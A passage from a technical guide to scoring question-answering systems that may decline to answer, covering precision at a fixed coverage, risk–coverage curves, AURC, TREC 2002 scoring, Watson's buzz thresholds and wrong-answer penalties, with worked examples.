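| MRR with NIL allowed | 0.525 | 0.660 | 0.675 | 0.601 |
| The same, with A hedging | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.708 | 0.601 |
| RR′ | 0.600 | 0.680 | 0.700 | 0.608 |

Both repairs rank B first on the original test, where 30% of the questions are unanswerable, but plain MRR did not. A can close most of the gap by hedging, without improving any of its answers. When 10% of the questions are unanswerable, about the share at TREC 2001, A leads in every row, even though only 54% of the answers it shows are correct, compared with 85% for B.

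If both systems submit only what they show users, B leads at 10% too, by 0.608 to 0.590 on RR′. But B gets no credit for declining answerable questions that it would have gotten wrong. If it answered the 24 answerable questions it now declines, its score would go up, even though 22 of the new answers would be wrong and only 2 correct. Correcting this requires an explicit penalty for wrong answers.

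## Reporting precision at a stated answered rate

A team can't set a penalty for wrong answers until it decides how much harm they do. If it isn't ready to decide, it can still compare systems fairly by making each one answer the same share of the questions and measuring the precision of those answers. "B is right 80% of the time when it answers half of the questions" is a usable result, as long as the team also reports the five outcome counts.

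### How to calculate it

1. Choose a coverage, say 50%, before looking at any results.
2. Turn off the threshold and run the system on every test question, saving its top answer and confidence score.
3. Sort the questions from highest to lowest confidence.
4. Count the top 50% as answered and the rest as declined.
5. Mark the answers and fill in the five counts.

A's scores are unrelated to correctness, so its middle column gives the counts to expect on average.

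| | A, answering everything | A at 50% coverage | B at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 42 | 21 | 40 |
| Wrong answer, answerable question | 28 | 14 | 6 |
| Wrong answer, unanswerable question | 30 | 15 | 4 |
| Declined, answerable | 0 | 35 | 24 |
| Declined, unanswerable | 0 | 15 | 26 |
| Precision on answered questions | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Question-level F1 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

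At the same coverage, A gives 29 wrong answers and B gives 10.

Some papers use fewer counts. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) sorts results into right answers, wrong answers, right abstentions and wrong abstentions. Four counts are easier to read, but they merge the two kinds of wrong answer, so a reader can't adjust the precision to a different share of unanswerable questions.

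It also helps to know the best precision possible. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) derives it from a system with perfect confidence scores, which would answer all the questions it gets right before any it gets wrong. If a is the system's accuracy when it answers everything and c is the coverage:

highest possible precision = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

A and B have an accuracy of 0.42, so neither could exceed a precision of 0.42/0.50, or 0.84, at 50% coverage. B's 0.80 is close to that limit, so its developers would gain little from better confidence scores and should work on its answers. A has the same limit but only half the precision, so its developers should work on its confidence scores.

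Requiring high coverage can force errors. If 30% of the test questions are unanswerable, a system that has to answer 90% of all questions will give at least 20 wrong answers per 100. Thakur and colleagues avoid this by setting a minimum for the share of *answerable* questions that a model attempts. With the minimum at 95% and no documents to search, the best model declined to answer only 21.0% of the unanswerable questions. With one search, Gemma 4 31B met the same minimum and declined 83.3% of the unanswerable ones.

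### Coverage at a required precision

The same sorted list also shows the reverse, how much a system can answer while staying reliable enough. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) uses C@80, the largest coverage at which at least 80% of the answers are correct. *ASPEST* (2023) defines both forms for any target, as the highest accuracy at or above a given coverage and the highest coverage at or above a given accuracy.

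B's coverage at 80% precision is between 50% and 52%. Only two correct answers remain among the questions it declined, so it can get at most 42 right, and 42 out of 53 is below 80%. A's coverage should be zero, but there is about a one-in-ten chance that at least four of its five most confident answers are right, which would give it a coverage of 5% or more by chance. The evaluator should therefore ignore any coverage based on only a few answers.

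The choice between the two forms depends on what the organisation can't change. A university office whose staff can handle only three in ten student questions needs an assistant that answers the other seven, so it should fix coverage at 70% and compare precision. A pharmacy that won't accept more than one wrong answer in a hundred should fix precision at 99% and compare coverage. Fixed coverage also makes it easier for developers to compare versions of one system, because every version is judged on the same number of answers.

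### IBM's Watson

IBM used precision at a stated answered rate to develop Watson, a computer system that played the US television quiz *Jeopardy!* In the main rounds, the host reads out a clue and the first of three players to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and gives the other two players a chance to answer. A player who stays silent loses nothing, so each player benefits from knowing which of their answers to trust.

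Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, estimated that a computer would have to answer about 70% of the clues with more than 80% precision, taking three seconds or less for each. They left betting and the choice of clues out of their tests and plotted precision against the percentage of clues answered (coverage). To explain the plot, they described two imaginary systems that would each get 40% right if they answered every clue. The one with perfect confidence scores would have 80% precision when it answered half of the clues, while the one with meaningless scores would have 40% precision however many it answered.

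The plot also shows how human champions did in nearly 2,000 past games. Winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues with 85% to 95% precision. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62% of the clues on average, with 92% precision. The comparison with Watson isn't exact, because human winners could answer a clue only if nobody else was faster, and Watson had no rivals in these tests.

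IBM started with PIQUANT, a system it had developed over six years that ranked among the top three to five at TREC. Ferrucci and colleagues spent four weeks adapting it and tried it on 500 clues.

| System | Clues answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |

They adopted Watson's basic design in late 2007, after attempts to improve PIQUANT had failed. The last two rows have the same coverage, so they can be compared directly. For every 100 clues, Watson went from 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones to about 60 right and 10 wrong. Better confidence scores could have raised precision further. In 2010, Watson was right about 67% of the time when it answered every clue, so perfect confidence scores would have given a precision of about 96% at 70% answered.

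The team used a form of hits@k, but only for the search stage. They chose how many search results to fetch by aiming to have the right answer among the first 250 candidates for about 85% of clues.

Watson pressed the buzzer when its confidence passed a threshold. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, explain why this was usually set near 50%. If a clue is worth V dollars and the answer has a probability p of being right, buzzing changes the score on average by:

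pV − (1 − p)V = (2p − 1)V

This is positive when p is above 0.5. The best threshold is in fact slightly lower, because a player who stays silent leaves the clue to the opponents. Let G be the gain in the chance of winning the game from a right answer, and N the change from staying silent, which is negative. A wrong answer loses about G and also leaves the clue to the opponents, so buzzing pays when:

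pG + (1 − p)(N − G) ≥ N, or p ≥ G/(2G − N)

For a $1,000 clue early in the game, Tesauro and colleagues estimate G at 3.25 percentage points and N at −0.96, which gives a threshold of 0.436. They still consider 50% a sensible threshold, because Watson was slightly overconfident around that level and many of its wrong answers revealed the right one.

*Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011) reports Ferrucci as saying that Watson's threshold went up when it was ahead and down when it was behind. Tesauro and colleagues explain more precisely that the threshold stayed near 50% for most of the game and moved sharply only near the end. In one example, the last clue before the final round is worth $2,000 and the opponents have $13,000 and $6,600. Watson's threshold is 0.12 if it has just under $13,000 and 0.65 if it has just over. Plotting precision at many coverages was therefore more useful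 to IBM than a single figure would have been. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) similarly reports coverage and precision at each of several levels of stakes for a program that answers clinical questions from a database.

In the final round, every player has to answer. In one televised game, the category was "U.S. Cities" and Watson answered "Toronto". Gianchandani reports that Watson's confidence in Toronto was only 14%, and that Chicago, the right answer, was second at 11%. On an ordinary clue, Watson would not have answered. Reciprocal rank would have given this list a score of 0.5.

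### Recent assistants

*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) reports results at fixed coverages for a system that answers from retrieved documents. The system was tested on a deliberately biased version of Natural Questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision.

| Coverage | Precision | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
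| 100% | 52.6% | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| 80% | 62.0% | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| 50% | 78.0% | 39.0 | 11.0 |

Declining the 20 least confident answers removes 17 wrong ones and 3 right ones. Declining the next 30 removes about 19 wrong ones and 11 right ones, so the assistant loses more right answers for each wrong one it avoids. A company could use these counts to decide how many answers to decline.

GOV.UK Chat answers the public's questions from UK government guidance. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports figures for a single setting, at which its answers are 90% accurate and it answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If both figures describe the same questions, users get about 79 accurate answers, 9 inaccurate ones and 12 refusals per 100 questions. Many of the inaccurate answers are right but incomplete.

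Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists correct handling of out-of-scope questions among its evaluation criteria, but doesn't report how often Chat answers them. If a third of users' questions were out of scope and Chat answered a tenth of those when it should have declined, its precision over all questions would be about 85% instead of 90%.

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests, but without the answered rate for those tests, nobody outside the team can tell how much of the improvement came from declining more often. The developers also taught Chat to ask for details when a question is ambiguous. A report should state whether such a reply counts as an answer, because that choice changes the answered rate.

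*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares three commercial products that answer from retrieved documents. Their precision is nearly the same, but they decline very different numbers of questions. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Product | Declined | Precision | Right answers per 1,000 questions | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 11.1% | 97.5% | 867 | 22 |
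| OpenAI | 3.3% | 98.0% | 948 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.2% | 97.0% | 968 | 30 |

Although these coverages differ, the products can sometimes be compared without confidence scores. If OpenAI's product declined another 78 questions at random, its coverage would match CustomGPT.ai's and its precision would stay at 98% on average. OpenAI's product is therefore probably at least as good as CustomGPT.ai's at that coverage, although the margins of error for the two precisions overlap. This method can't show whether OpenAI's product is better than Gemini, which answers more questions with lower precision.

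### Ways to get a misleading figure

The most common mistake is to report precision without the answered rate. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which describes a tool for searching the biology literature, reports both. On questions about biological databases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.4 without the tool had almost the same precision (50.6% and 50.5%). But Claude answered 25.4% of the questions and GPT-5.4 answered 74.2%, so GPT-5.4 gave nearly three times as many correct answers.

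Adding the tool to an older model, GPT-4o, raised precision on these questions from 42.8% to 53.8%. It also cut coverage from 46.7% to 32.9%, and the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 20.0% to 17.7%. Wrong answers fell further, from about 27% to 15%, so many users would still prefer the new version. (The two versions were tested on slightly different sets of questions.)

An assistant can answer fewer questions and still give more correct answers. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that, in one configuration, answered 62.8% of a set of answerable questions, while the bare language model answered 84.4%. The error rate among those answers was 10.4% for the assistant and 51.8% for the bare model. Per 100 questions, the assistant gave about 56 correct answers and the bare model about 41, because the assistant found better answers as well as declining more often.

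A system can also reach high precision by answering only trivial questions. If half the questions people ask a museum assistant are about opening hours, it can have high precision at 50% coverage even if it can't answer anything else. Averaging over kinds of question may not reveal this. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) uses 18 standard questions and averages the precision on each, but leaves out any question that a method never answers. A method that was 95% right on three easy questions and never answered the other 15 would score 95%. Reporting coverage for each kind of question would show which kinds the method doesn't answer.

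Splitting the results too finely also makes error rates unreliable. *MuninAI* bases some of its error rates on only three to seven answers and warns that these are too few to interpret. Without the counts, a reader could mistake a 33% error rate from one wrong answer out of three for a meaningful result.

Ties in confidence can make the chosen coverage impossible to reach without splitting a group of tied questions. Suppose an assistant answers each question five times and uses the share of matching answers as its confidence. Many questions will then get the same score. On a test of 100 questions, 38 score 1.0, of which 34 are right, and 24 score 0.8, of which 12 are right. To reach 50% coverage, the evaluator has to take 12 of the 24 questions tied at 0.8. Precision could range from 34/50 to 46/50, or 0.68 to 0.92, depending on how the software orders them.

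Answering a random subset of the tied questions would give an average precision of 0.80, which is fair for comparing systems, but a plain threshold can't produce that result. With a threshold, the assistant can answer either 38% of the questions at 0.89 precision or 62% at 0.74, so a buyer needs both results. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) makes a similar allowance by comparing systems at 50%, 70%, 90% and full coverage "where attainable".

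Listing the coverages in advance also stops a team from picking the one that favours its own system. In the Watson project, Ferrucci and colleagues compared a system that searched text with one that looked up facts in a database. The database system was more precise on the few clues it was surest about, and the text system was better when both had to answer every clue. A team that chose the coverage afterwards could have presented either system as the winner.

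A threshold chosen on held-out data avoids this, but it won't give exactly the intended coverage on the test set. In *SelectiveNet* (2019), two image-classification methods were set to answer 75% of the test images, but one answered 64.2% and the other 80.2%. Comparing their precision as if both had answered 75% would favour the method that answered fewer images, so the report should give the coverage each one reached.

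## Drawing the risk–coverage curve and summarising it

Precision at a stated coverage describes a system at one threshold. A *risk–coverage curve* shows every threshold by plotting selective risk, the error rate among the given answers, against coverage. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. This is convenient for comparing systems before anyone has chosen a threshold, but a system with a smaller area can still have a higher error rate at the coverage a company plans to use.

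### Drawing the curve

1. Turn off the threshold, mark the system's top answer to every question, and sort the questions from highest to lowest confidence, as for precision at a stated coverage.
2. Go down the list one question at a time. At each question, coverage is the number of questions so far divided by the total, and selective risk is the number of wrong answers so far divided by the number of questions so far.
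3. Plot coverage along the bottom and selective risk up the side. If several questions share a confidence score, plot only the point after the last of them.

The right-hand end of the curve is the error rate when the system answers everything. Raising the threshold moves the system left along the curve, so a good confidence score makes the curve fall towards the left. System A's curve is flat on average, at 0.58. B's curve also ends at 0.58, but falls to 0.20 at half coverage. IBM's plot of Watson's precision is the same kind of curve upside down. A model without a confidence score has only one point.

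The idea of rejecting doubtful cases is old. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1957 paper by Chow on machines that read printed characters. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) credits the risk–coverage curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener, whose 2010 paper on selective classification studied the trade-off between risk and coverage.

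### The area under the curve

The *area under the risk–coverage curve* (AURC) is the mean selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced it in 2018. For n questions, with eᵢ as the number of wrong answers among the i most confident:

AURC = (e₁/1 + e₂/2 + … + eₙ/n) / n

Suppose two new systems, C and D, each answer ten questions. The table lists their answers from most to least confident.

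| Coverage | C's next answer | C's risk | D's next answer | D's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 0 | wrong | 1.000 |
| 20% | right | 0 | right | 0.500 |
| 30% | right | 0 | wrong | 0.667 |
| 40% | wrong | 0.250 | right | 0.500 |
| 50% | right | 0.200 | right | 0.400 |
| 60% | right | 0.167 | wrong | 0.500 |
| 70% | wrong | 0.286 | right | 0.429 |
| 80% | wrong | 0.375 | right | 0.375 |
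| 90% | wrong | 0.444 | wrong | 0.444 |
| 100% | wrong | 0.500 | right | 0.400 |
| Mean (AURC) | | 0.222 | | 0.521 |

D gets six questions right and C only five, but D has a much worse curve. If both systems answer six questions, C gets five right and one wrong, while D gets three right and three wrong. D is ahead only when it has to answer every question, because its extra right answer is the one it is least confident about.

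By the same formula, A's AURC is 0.58 on average. B's is about 0.32 if its errors are spread evenly within the half of the questions it answers and within the half it declines. With 42 right answers in 100, the lowest possible AURC for either is 0.22.

Programs calculate the area in different ways, and the choice matters on small tests. Some join the points with straight lines and add the areas of the trapezoids underneath. Zhou and colleagues also study a version that replaces the sums with logarithms.

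| Method | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ten risks | 0.222 | 0.521 |
| Trapezoids from 10% to 100% coverage | 0.197 | 0.451 |
| Logarithmic weights | 0.208 | 0.450 |

The methods' results converge as the test set grows, but a team should calculate every system's AURC with the same program instead of copying figures from different papers.

### TREC 2002

TREC used the same quantity in 2002, before it had its current name. Voorhees's *Evaluating the Evaluation* explains that the organisers asked for exactly one response per question, after three years of accepting lists of five. Each response was either NIL or an exact answer with a supporting document. Each system also had to sort all 500 questions by confidence in its responses, from highest to lowest. The organisers wanted to test whether systems could detect when they had found a right answer.

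The questions came from the logs of two web search engines, and the answers had to come from a collection of about a million news articles. For 46 questions, nobody found an answer in the collection, so NIL was the correct response.

The organisers scored each run with the *confidence-weighted score*. For Q questions, with cᵢ as the number of correct responses among the first i:

confidence-weighted score = (c₁/1 + c₂/2 + … + c_Q/Q) / Q

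It equals one minus AURC:

1. cᵢ/i is the share of the i most confident responses that are correct, which is the precision at a coverage of i/Q.
2. Precision is one minus selective risk, so cᵢ/i = 1 − eᵢ/i.
3. Averaging both sides over every i gives 1 − AURC.

C would therefore score 0.778 and D 0.479.

Similarly, in two real runs, exactanswer had a higher confidence-weighted score than pris2002, even though it got 271 of the 500 questions right and pris2002 got 290. A run with 271 right answers could score from about 0.18, if all its wrong answers came first, to 0.87, if all its right answers came first. Random order would give about 0.54.

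Almost all systems used question type to sort their questions, since some types are easier than others. Some used the score that had ranked the candidate answers, which works only if that score is comparable across questions. A few groups trained a confidence score on questions from earlier years.

Many systems returned NIL when they failed to find an answer, and put these responses last. This is sensible for an assistant, but it means that recognising unanswerable questions adds almost nothing to the score. A run with 46 correct NILs in its last 46 places would gain only about 0.004 from them, even though they make up 9% of the test. AURC has the same property, so a team that cares about false NILs still has to count them separately.

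Voorhees also checked how much the confidence-weighted score depends on who marks the answers. Three assessors judged every response independently, and they disagreed on about half of the responses that at least one of them thought were not simply wrong. Voorhees compared the official order of the runs with the order under each assessor's judgements alone. Kendall's tau averaged 0.930 for the confidence-weighted score and 0.945 for the number of right answers. Voorhees attributes the difference to the confidence-weighted score's sensitivity to judgements on the most confident responses. Any two runs that changed places had scores within 0.07 of each other.

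The choice of questions matters too. Voorhees repeatedly drew two separate random sets of questions and recorded how often they disagreed about which of two runs was better. Extrapolated to 500 questions, the results implied that a score difference of 0.05 would favour the wrong run about 8% of the time, and that this error rate would fall below 5% only for differences of at least 0.07. By this standard, pris2002 was level with the two runs below it, but not with exactanswer.

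### Accuracy and ordering in one number

AURC depends both on how many answers are right and on how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so very different systems can have the same AURC. C is right only half the time, but its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones well, which gives it an AURC of 0.222. A system that was right 78% of the time but had meaningless confidence scores would have an AURC of 0.22 on average. C's developers should work on its answers, while the other system's developers should work on its confidence scores.

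Geifman and colleagues tried to isolate the ordering with *excess AURC*. This is the system's AURC minus the lowest AURC possible with the same number of right answers, which it would get by ranking every right answer above every wrong one. C's lowest possible AURC is 0.177, so its excess is 0.045. D's is 0.113, so its excess is 0.409.

The subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy, as Traub and colleagues point out from earlier work. We can see this by calculating the excess for systems whose scores are meaningless. On a large test, with a as the accuracy when the system answers everything:

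1. Averaging one minus the highest possible precision, from the previous section, over all coverages gives a lowest possible AURC of 1 − a + a ln a.
2. With meaningless scores, AURC is 1 − a on average.
3. The excess is the difference, −a ln a.

If two systems assign confidence scores at random, the excess area under the risk–coverage curve, compared with a perfect ordering of the same answers, is about 0.35 for a system with 50% accuracy and 0.09 for one with 90%. The more accurate system appears to order its answers far better, although both sets of confidence scores are useless.

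Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), avoids this problem. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no better than chance. C has 5 right answers and 5 wrong ones. The right answer has the higher score in 23 of the 25 possible pairs, so C's AUROC is 0.92. D's is 9/24, or 0.375, so D would do better with its confidence scores reversed.

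AUROC has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't depend on how many answers are right. It is 1 both for a system that gets one question in ten right and is most confident about that one, and for a system that gets nine in ten right and is least confident about its only error. Anyone who reports AUROC should therefore also report accuracy.

### The weight of a confident error

An error high in the list raises the risk at every later point on the curve, and it raises it most at low coverages, where there are few other answers to dilute it. Traub and colleagues work out how much one error adds to AURC. If the error is in place t of n:

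contribution = (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/n) / n

In a test of ten questions, an error in first place adds 0.293 to the AURC and an error in last place adds 0.010. D's error in first place therefore accounts for more than half of its AURC. If that answer had been right, D would have had seven right answers and an AURC of 0.229, which is still slightly worse than C's with five right answers. In a test of 500 questions, an error in first place adds about 3,400 times as much as one in last place.

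Zhou and colleagues derive the weights for an unlimited supply of questions. An error on a question has a weight of −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of all questions with confidence no higher than that question's. The average weight is 1, but the weight is 2.3 at the 90th percentile of confidence and 4.6 at the 99th, and it has no upper limit. In a test of n questions, the weight can't exceed 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 2.9 for ten questions. This is one reason AURC from a small test is a biased estimate of the true value.

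Weighting confident errors heavily can be justified, because no practical threshold will stop them, but they are also the errors most likely to be mistakes in the marking. Traub and colleagues compared two confidence scores on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One came from a more accurate model and had the better AUROC, but the other had the better AURC. A handful of very confident errors out of 446 caused this, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. In a question-answering test, the equivalent is a confident answer to a question wrongly labelled unanswerable, so it is worth checking the most confident errors by hand before calculating AURC.

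Traub and colleagues propose to replace selective risk with *generalised risk*, which divides the wrong answers so far by all the questions in the test instead of only the answered ones:

generalised risk = eᵢ/n = coverage × selective risk

The area under this curve is the share of all questions answered wrongly, averaged over every coverage. Errors still count for more when the system is confident, but their weight falls by the same amount with each place down the list. In a test of ten questions, an error in first place adds 0.10, one in second place 0.09, and one in last place 0.01. The errors add up to 0.17 for C and 0.25 for D.

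For a large test, the area also has a simple formula:

area = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

The last term depends only on accuracy and would remain even if the ordering were perfect. The term before it is the penalty for ranking wrong answers above right ones. C's total is 0.145, with 0.020 from ordering and 0.125 from accuracy. D's total is 0.23, with 0.150 from ordering and 0.080 from accuracy. These totals are slightly lower than the simple sums because the formula treats coverage as continuous. D's main fault is its ordering, while C's is its accuracy.

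AURC can improve when a system gets worse in both respects, whereas this area can't. Here are two more sets of ten answers, again from most to least confident:

| Answers | Right | AUROC | AURC | Generalised-risk area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W R R R R R R W W W | 6 | 0.75 | 0.358 | 0.16 |
| R R R W W W W R W R | 5 | 0.64 | 0.328 | 0.24 |

The set in the top row has more right answers and a better AUROC, but a worse AURC because its most confident answer is wrong.

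To see how often the choice of area matters, Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six sets of images. Replacing AURC with the new area changed the best three methods on five of the six. The differences held up across 500 random resamples of each test set, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The study did not test question answering, where accuracy is often lower and the effect may differ in size.

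When coverage is fixed, selective risk and generalised risk rank systems in the same order. At 50% coverage, for example, generalised risk is half the selective risk for every system.

### Coverages nobody would use

Both areas average over every coverage from nearly zero to 100%. If a company's support staff can take only one question in five, its assistant has to answer at least 80%, so its performance at 10% coverage is irrelevant. But C's advantage comes largely from coverages that low. A *partial area* fixes this by averaging over only the coverages the company might use. Traub and colleagues suggest this for generalised risk, and the same can be done with AURC.

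| Coverages averaged | C's mean risk | D's mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | 0.222 | 0.521 |
| 70% to 100% | 0.401 | 0.412 |
| 80% to 100% | 0.440 | 0.406 |

D is the better choice for a company that will answer at least 80% of its questions. The team should choose the range of coverages in advance, as it would a single coverage.

Traub and colleagues recommend using the area under the curve to develop and compare methods, and results at a fixed setting for particular applications. A team that already knows its coverage should read the curve at that point and can ignore the area.

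### Scientific claims and medical questions

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) reports risk–coverage curves for six language models on two scientific tests. In PubMedQA, the model reads the abstract of a medical paper and answers a question with "yes", "no" or "maybe". In SciFact, it decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is not enough to tell.

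The language model doesn't give the verdict alone:

1. It splits the question or claim into a few conditions, usually two to four, and marks the critical ones.
2. A small separate model scores how strongly each sentence of evidence supports or contradicts each condition.
3. Fixed rules turn these scores into a verdict. For example, one contradicted critical condition is enough for "no".
4. The confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any critical condition.

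These are the results for PubMedQA. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and AURC.

| Model | Risk at 100% coverage | Risk at 90% | Risk at 80% | AURC | Excess AURC (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% | 0.389 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 0.411 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% | 0.444 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% | 0.429 | 0.20 |
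| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% | 0.443 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 0.464 | 0.18 |

Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that declining to answer sharply reduces errors, often halving the risk. On PubMedQA, this can only be true well below 80% coverage. Every model had a higher error rate after declining the 10% or 20% of questions with the lowest confidence scores than when it answered everything. These increases are small and may be due to chance, since all six models share the same questions and the same checking model. But an organisation that wanted to answer 80% of questions would gain nothing from this confidence score, even though every AURC is well below the risk at full coverage.

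Flan-T5, a small, old model, has the best AURC because it has the most right answers. By excess AURC, it is the worst of the six models and GPT-5.2 is the best. Excess AURC also depends on accuracy, so this ranking doesn't establish which model orders its answers best. The accuracies are also a weak measure of the models' general ability, because the fixed rules and the small checking model produce the verdicts.

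In a further test, Abdaljalil and colleagues left out the splitting step and checked each question as a whole. GPT-5.2's accuracy on PubMedQA rose from 35% to 55%, but its AURC improved only from 0.464 to 0.444. Uninformative confidence scores would give an AURC of 0.45 at 55% accuracy. The change therefore produced many more right answers but left the confidence scores almost uninformative. Judged by AURC alone, it would have looked like a slight improvement.

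The SciFact results look better. Mistral's risk falls from 59.5% at full coverage to 54.9% at 90% and 50.6% at 80%, and the other models are similar. Their AURCs (0.221 to 0.228) are slightly below the lowest values possible at their accuracies (0.229 to 0.238), probably because Abdaljalil and colleagues computed the area with trapezoids, which cut off some of it where the curve bends.

The SciFact test has a more serious problem. Without the evidence check, the system answered "not enough information" for every claim and scored 100%. When forced to choose between "supports" and "refutes", it scored 0%. Both results imply that "not enough information" was the right verdict for every claim in the test. Like NIL, that verdict is a statement about the evidence, which is different from declining to answer. Because the test had no supported or refuted claims, the SciFact curve is poor evidence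 of how the method would work on a normal mixture of claims.

### A relevance score and a trained critic

*Beyond Semantic Relevance*, whose results at three coverages appeared in the previous section, compares the curves of two scores for retrieved documents. It used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions that a language model had rewritten to include a false belief or a distracting remark, such as "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?" The right answer stays the same, but a search for matching text may return pages containing the same mistake.

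The first score comes from a standard *cross-encoder*, a model that reads the question and a document together and rates the document's relevance. The second comes from a "critic" trained to predict how often a document leads a language model to the right answer when the question is misleading. To train it, the researchers wrote five misleading versions of each training question and had a language model answer every version with one document at a time. A document that led to the right answer for four of the five versions got a score of 0.8.

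Training rewarded the critic for ranking the better documents for a question first and for predicting each document's actual score. The second reward is important for declining to answer because it makes scores comparable across questions.

Both systems reordered the same 100 search results and passed the best ones to the same language model. With the cross-encoder, precision was 40.9% at full coverage and the curve was nearly flat, so raising the threshold removed similar shares of the right and wrong answers. With the critic, precision rose from 52.6% at full coverage to 78.0% at half coverage.

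At 80% coverage, a perfect confidence score would have given a precision of 52.6/80, or 66%, so the critic's 62% was close to the limit. At 50% coverage the limit is 100%, and the critic was well below it. Below 10% coverage, the critic's curve became jagged and never settled at 100%, because a few of its most confident answers were wrong. Those errors would weigh heavily in AURC, though few assistants would run at such low coverage.

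The critic also ranked documents better. When the first search had found a passage with the answer, the critic put such a passage first 48.3% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the cross-encoder. Better ranking explains part of the gap at full coverage, but it can't explain why only one curve slopes.

The comparison favours the critic in one way, since it was trained on the same three kinds of misleading question that appear in the test, although a different language model wrote the test versions. A cross-encoder trained on the same material reached 48.0% at full coverage, but the published comparison of curves omits it. It is therefore unclear how much of the slope comes from the critic's design and how much from training on misleading questions.

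## Scoring with a price on wrong answers

A risk–coverage curve shows how a system performs at every threshold, but the best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a team can quantify that harm, it can give each system a single score. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the *wrong-answer penalty*. Setting L to zero gives accuracy, which is the same as hits@1 for a system that shows one answer.

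### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a system's best answer has a probability p of being correct.

1. Answering earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so it scores p − (1 − p)L on average.
2. Declining scores 0.
3. Answering is therefore better when p − (1 − p)L > 0, which rearranges to:

p > L/(1 + L)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, credit the approach to a 1970 paper by Chow, whose earlier work on character-reading machines came up in the previous section. The rule also works in reverse. If a company wants an answer only when the chance of being right is above t, the matching penalty is:

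L = t/(1 − t)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.99 |

*Jeopardy!* has a penalty of 1, so Watson's threshold was usually near 50%. On an exam with five options per question, a penalty of 1/4 makes a blind guess score zero on average.

The threshold applies to each answer separately. An assistant that answers only when its chance of being right is above 0.75 will normally have a precision well above 0.75, because most of its answers have a chance well above the threshold. A manager who wants 75% of all answers to be right would therefore choose a penalty below 3. The rule also assumes that the confidence score is a true probability. If only half of the answers scored at 0.8 are right, an assistant with a threshold of 0.75 will still give those answers and lose points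 on average.

Some researchers write the same rule on a different scale. With t at 0.75, these three versions always put systems in the same order:

| Version | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Reward for declining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Smaller points | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

The choice among the three versions matters only when someone averages scores over several thresholds. In the first version, a wrong answer scores 1 point lower than declining at t = 0.5 and 9 points lower at t = 0.9, so the strictest threshold dominates the average. In the other two, it scores 0.5 and 0.9 points lower.

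### The scores of A and B

On 100 questions, A gave 42 correct answers and 58 wrong ones. B gave 40 and 10.

| Penalty | A | B | Decline everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | −132 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | −480 | −50 | 0 |

B is ahead when 40 − 10L > 42 − 58L, which is true for any penalty above 1/24, or about 0.04.

The last column is a useful baseline, because a system with a negative score does more harm than good. With t as the threshold that matches the penalty, the average score per question is:

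score = coverage × (precision − t)/(1 − t)

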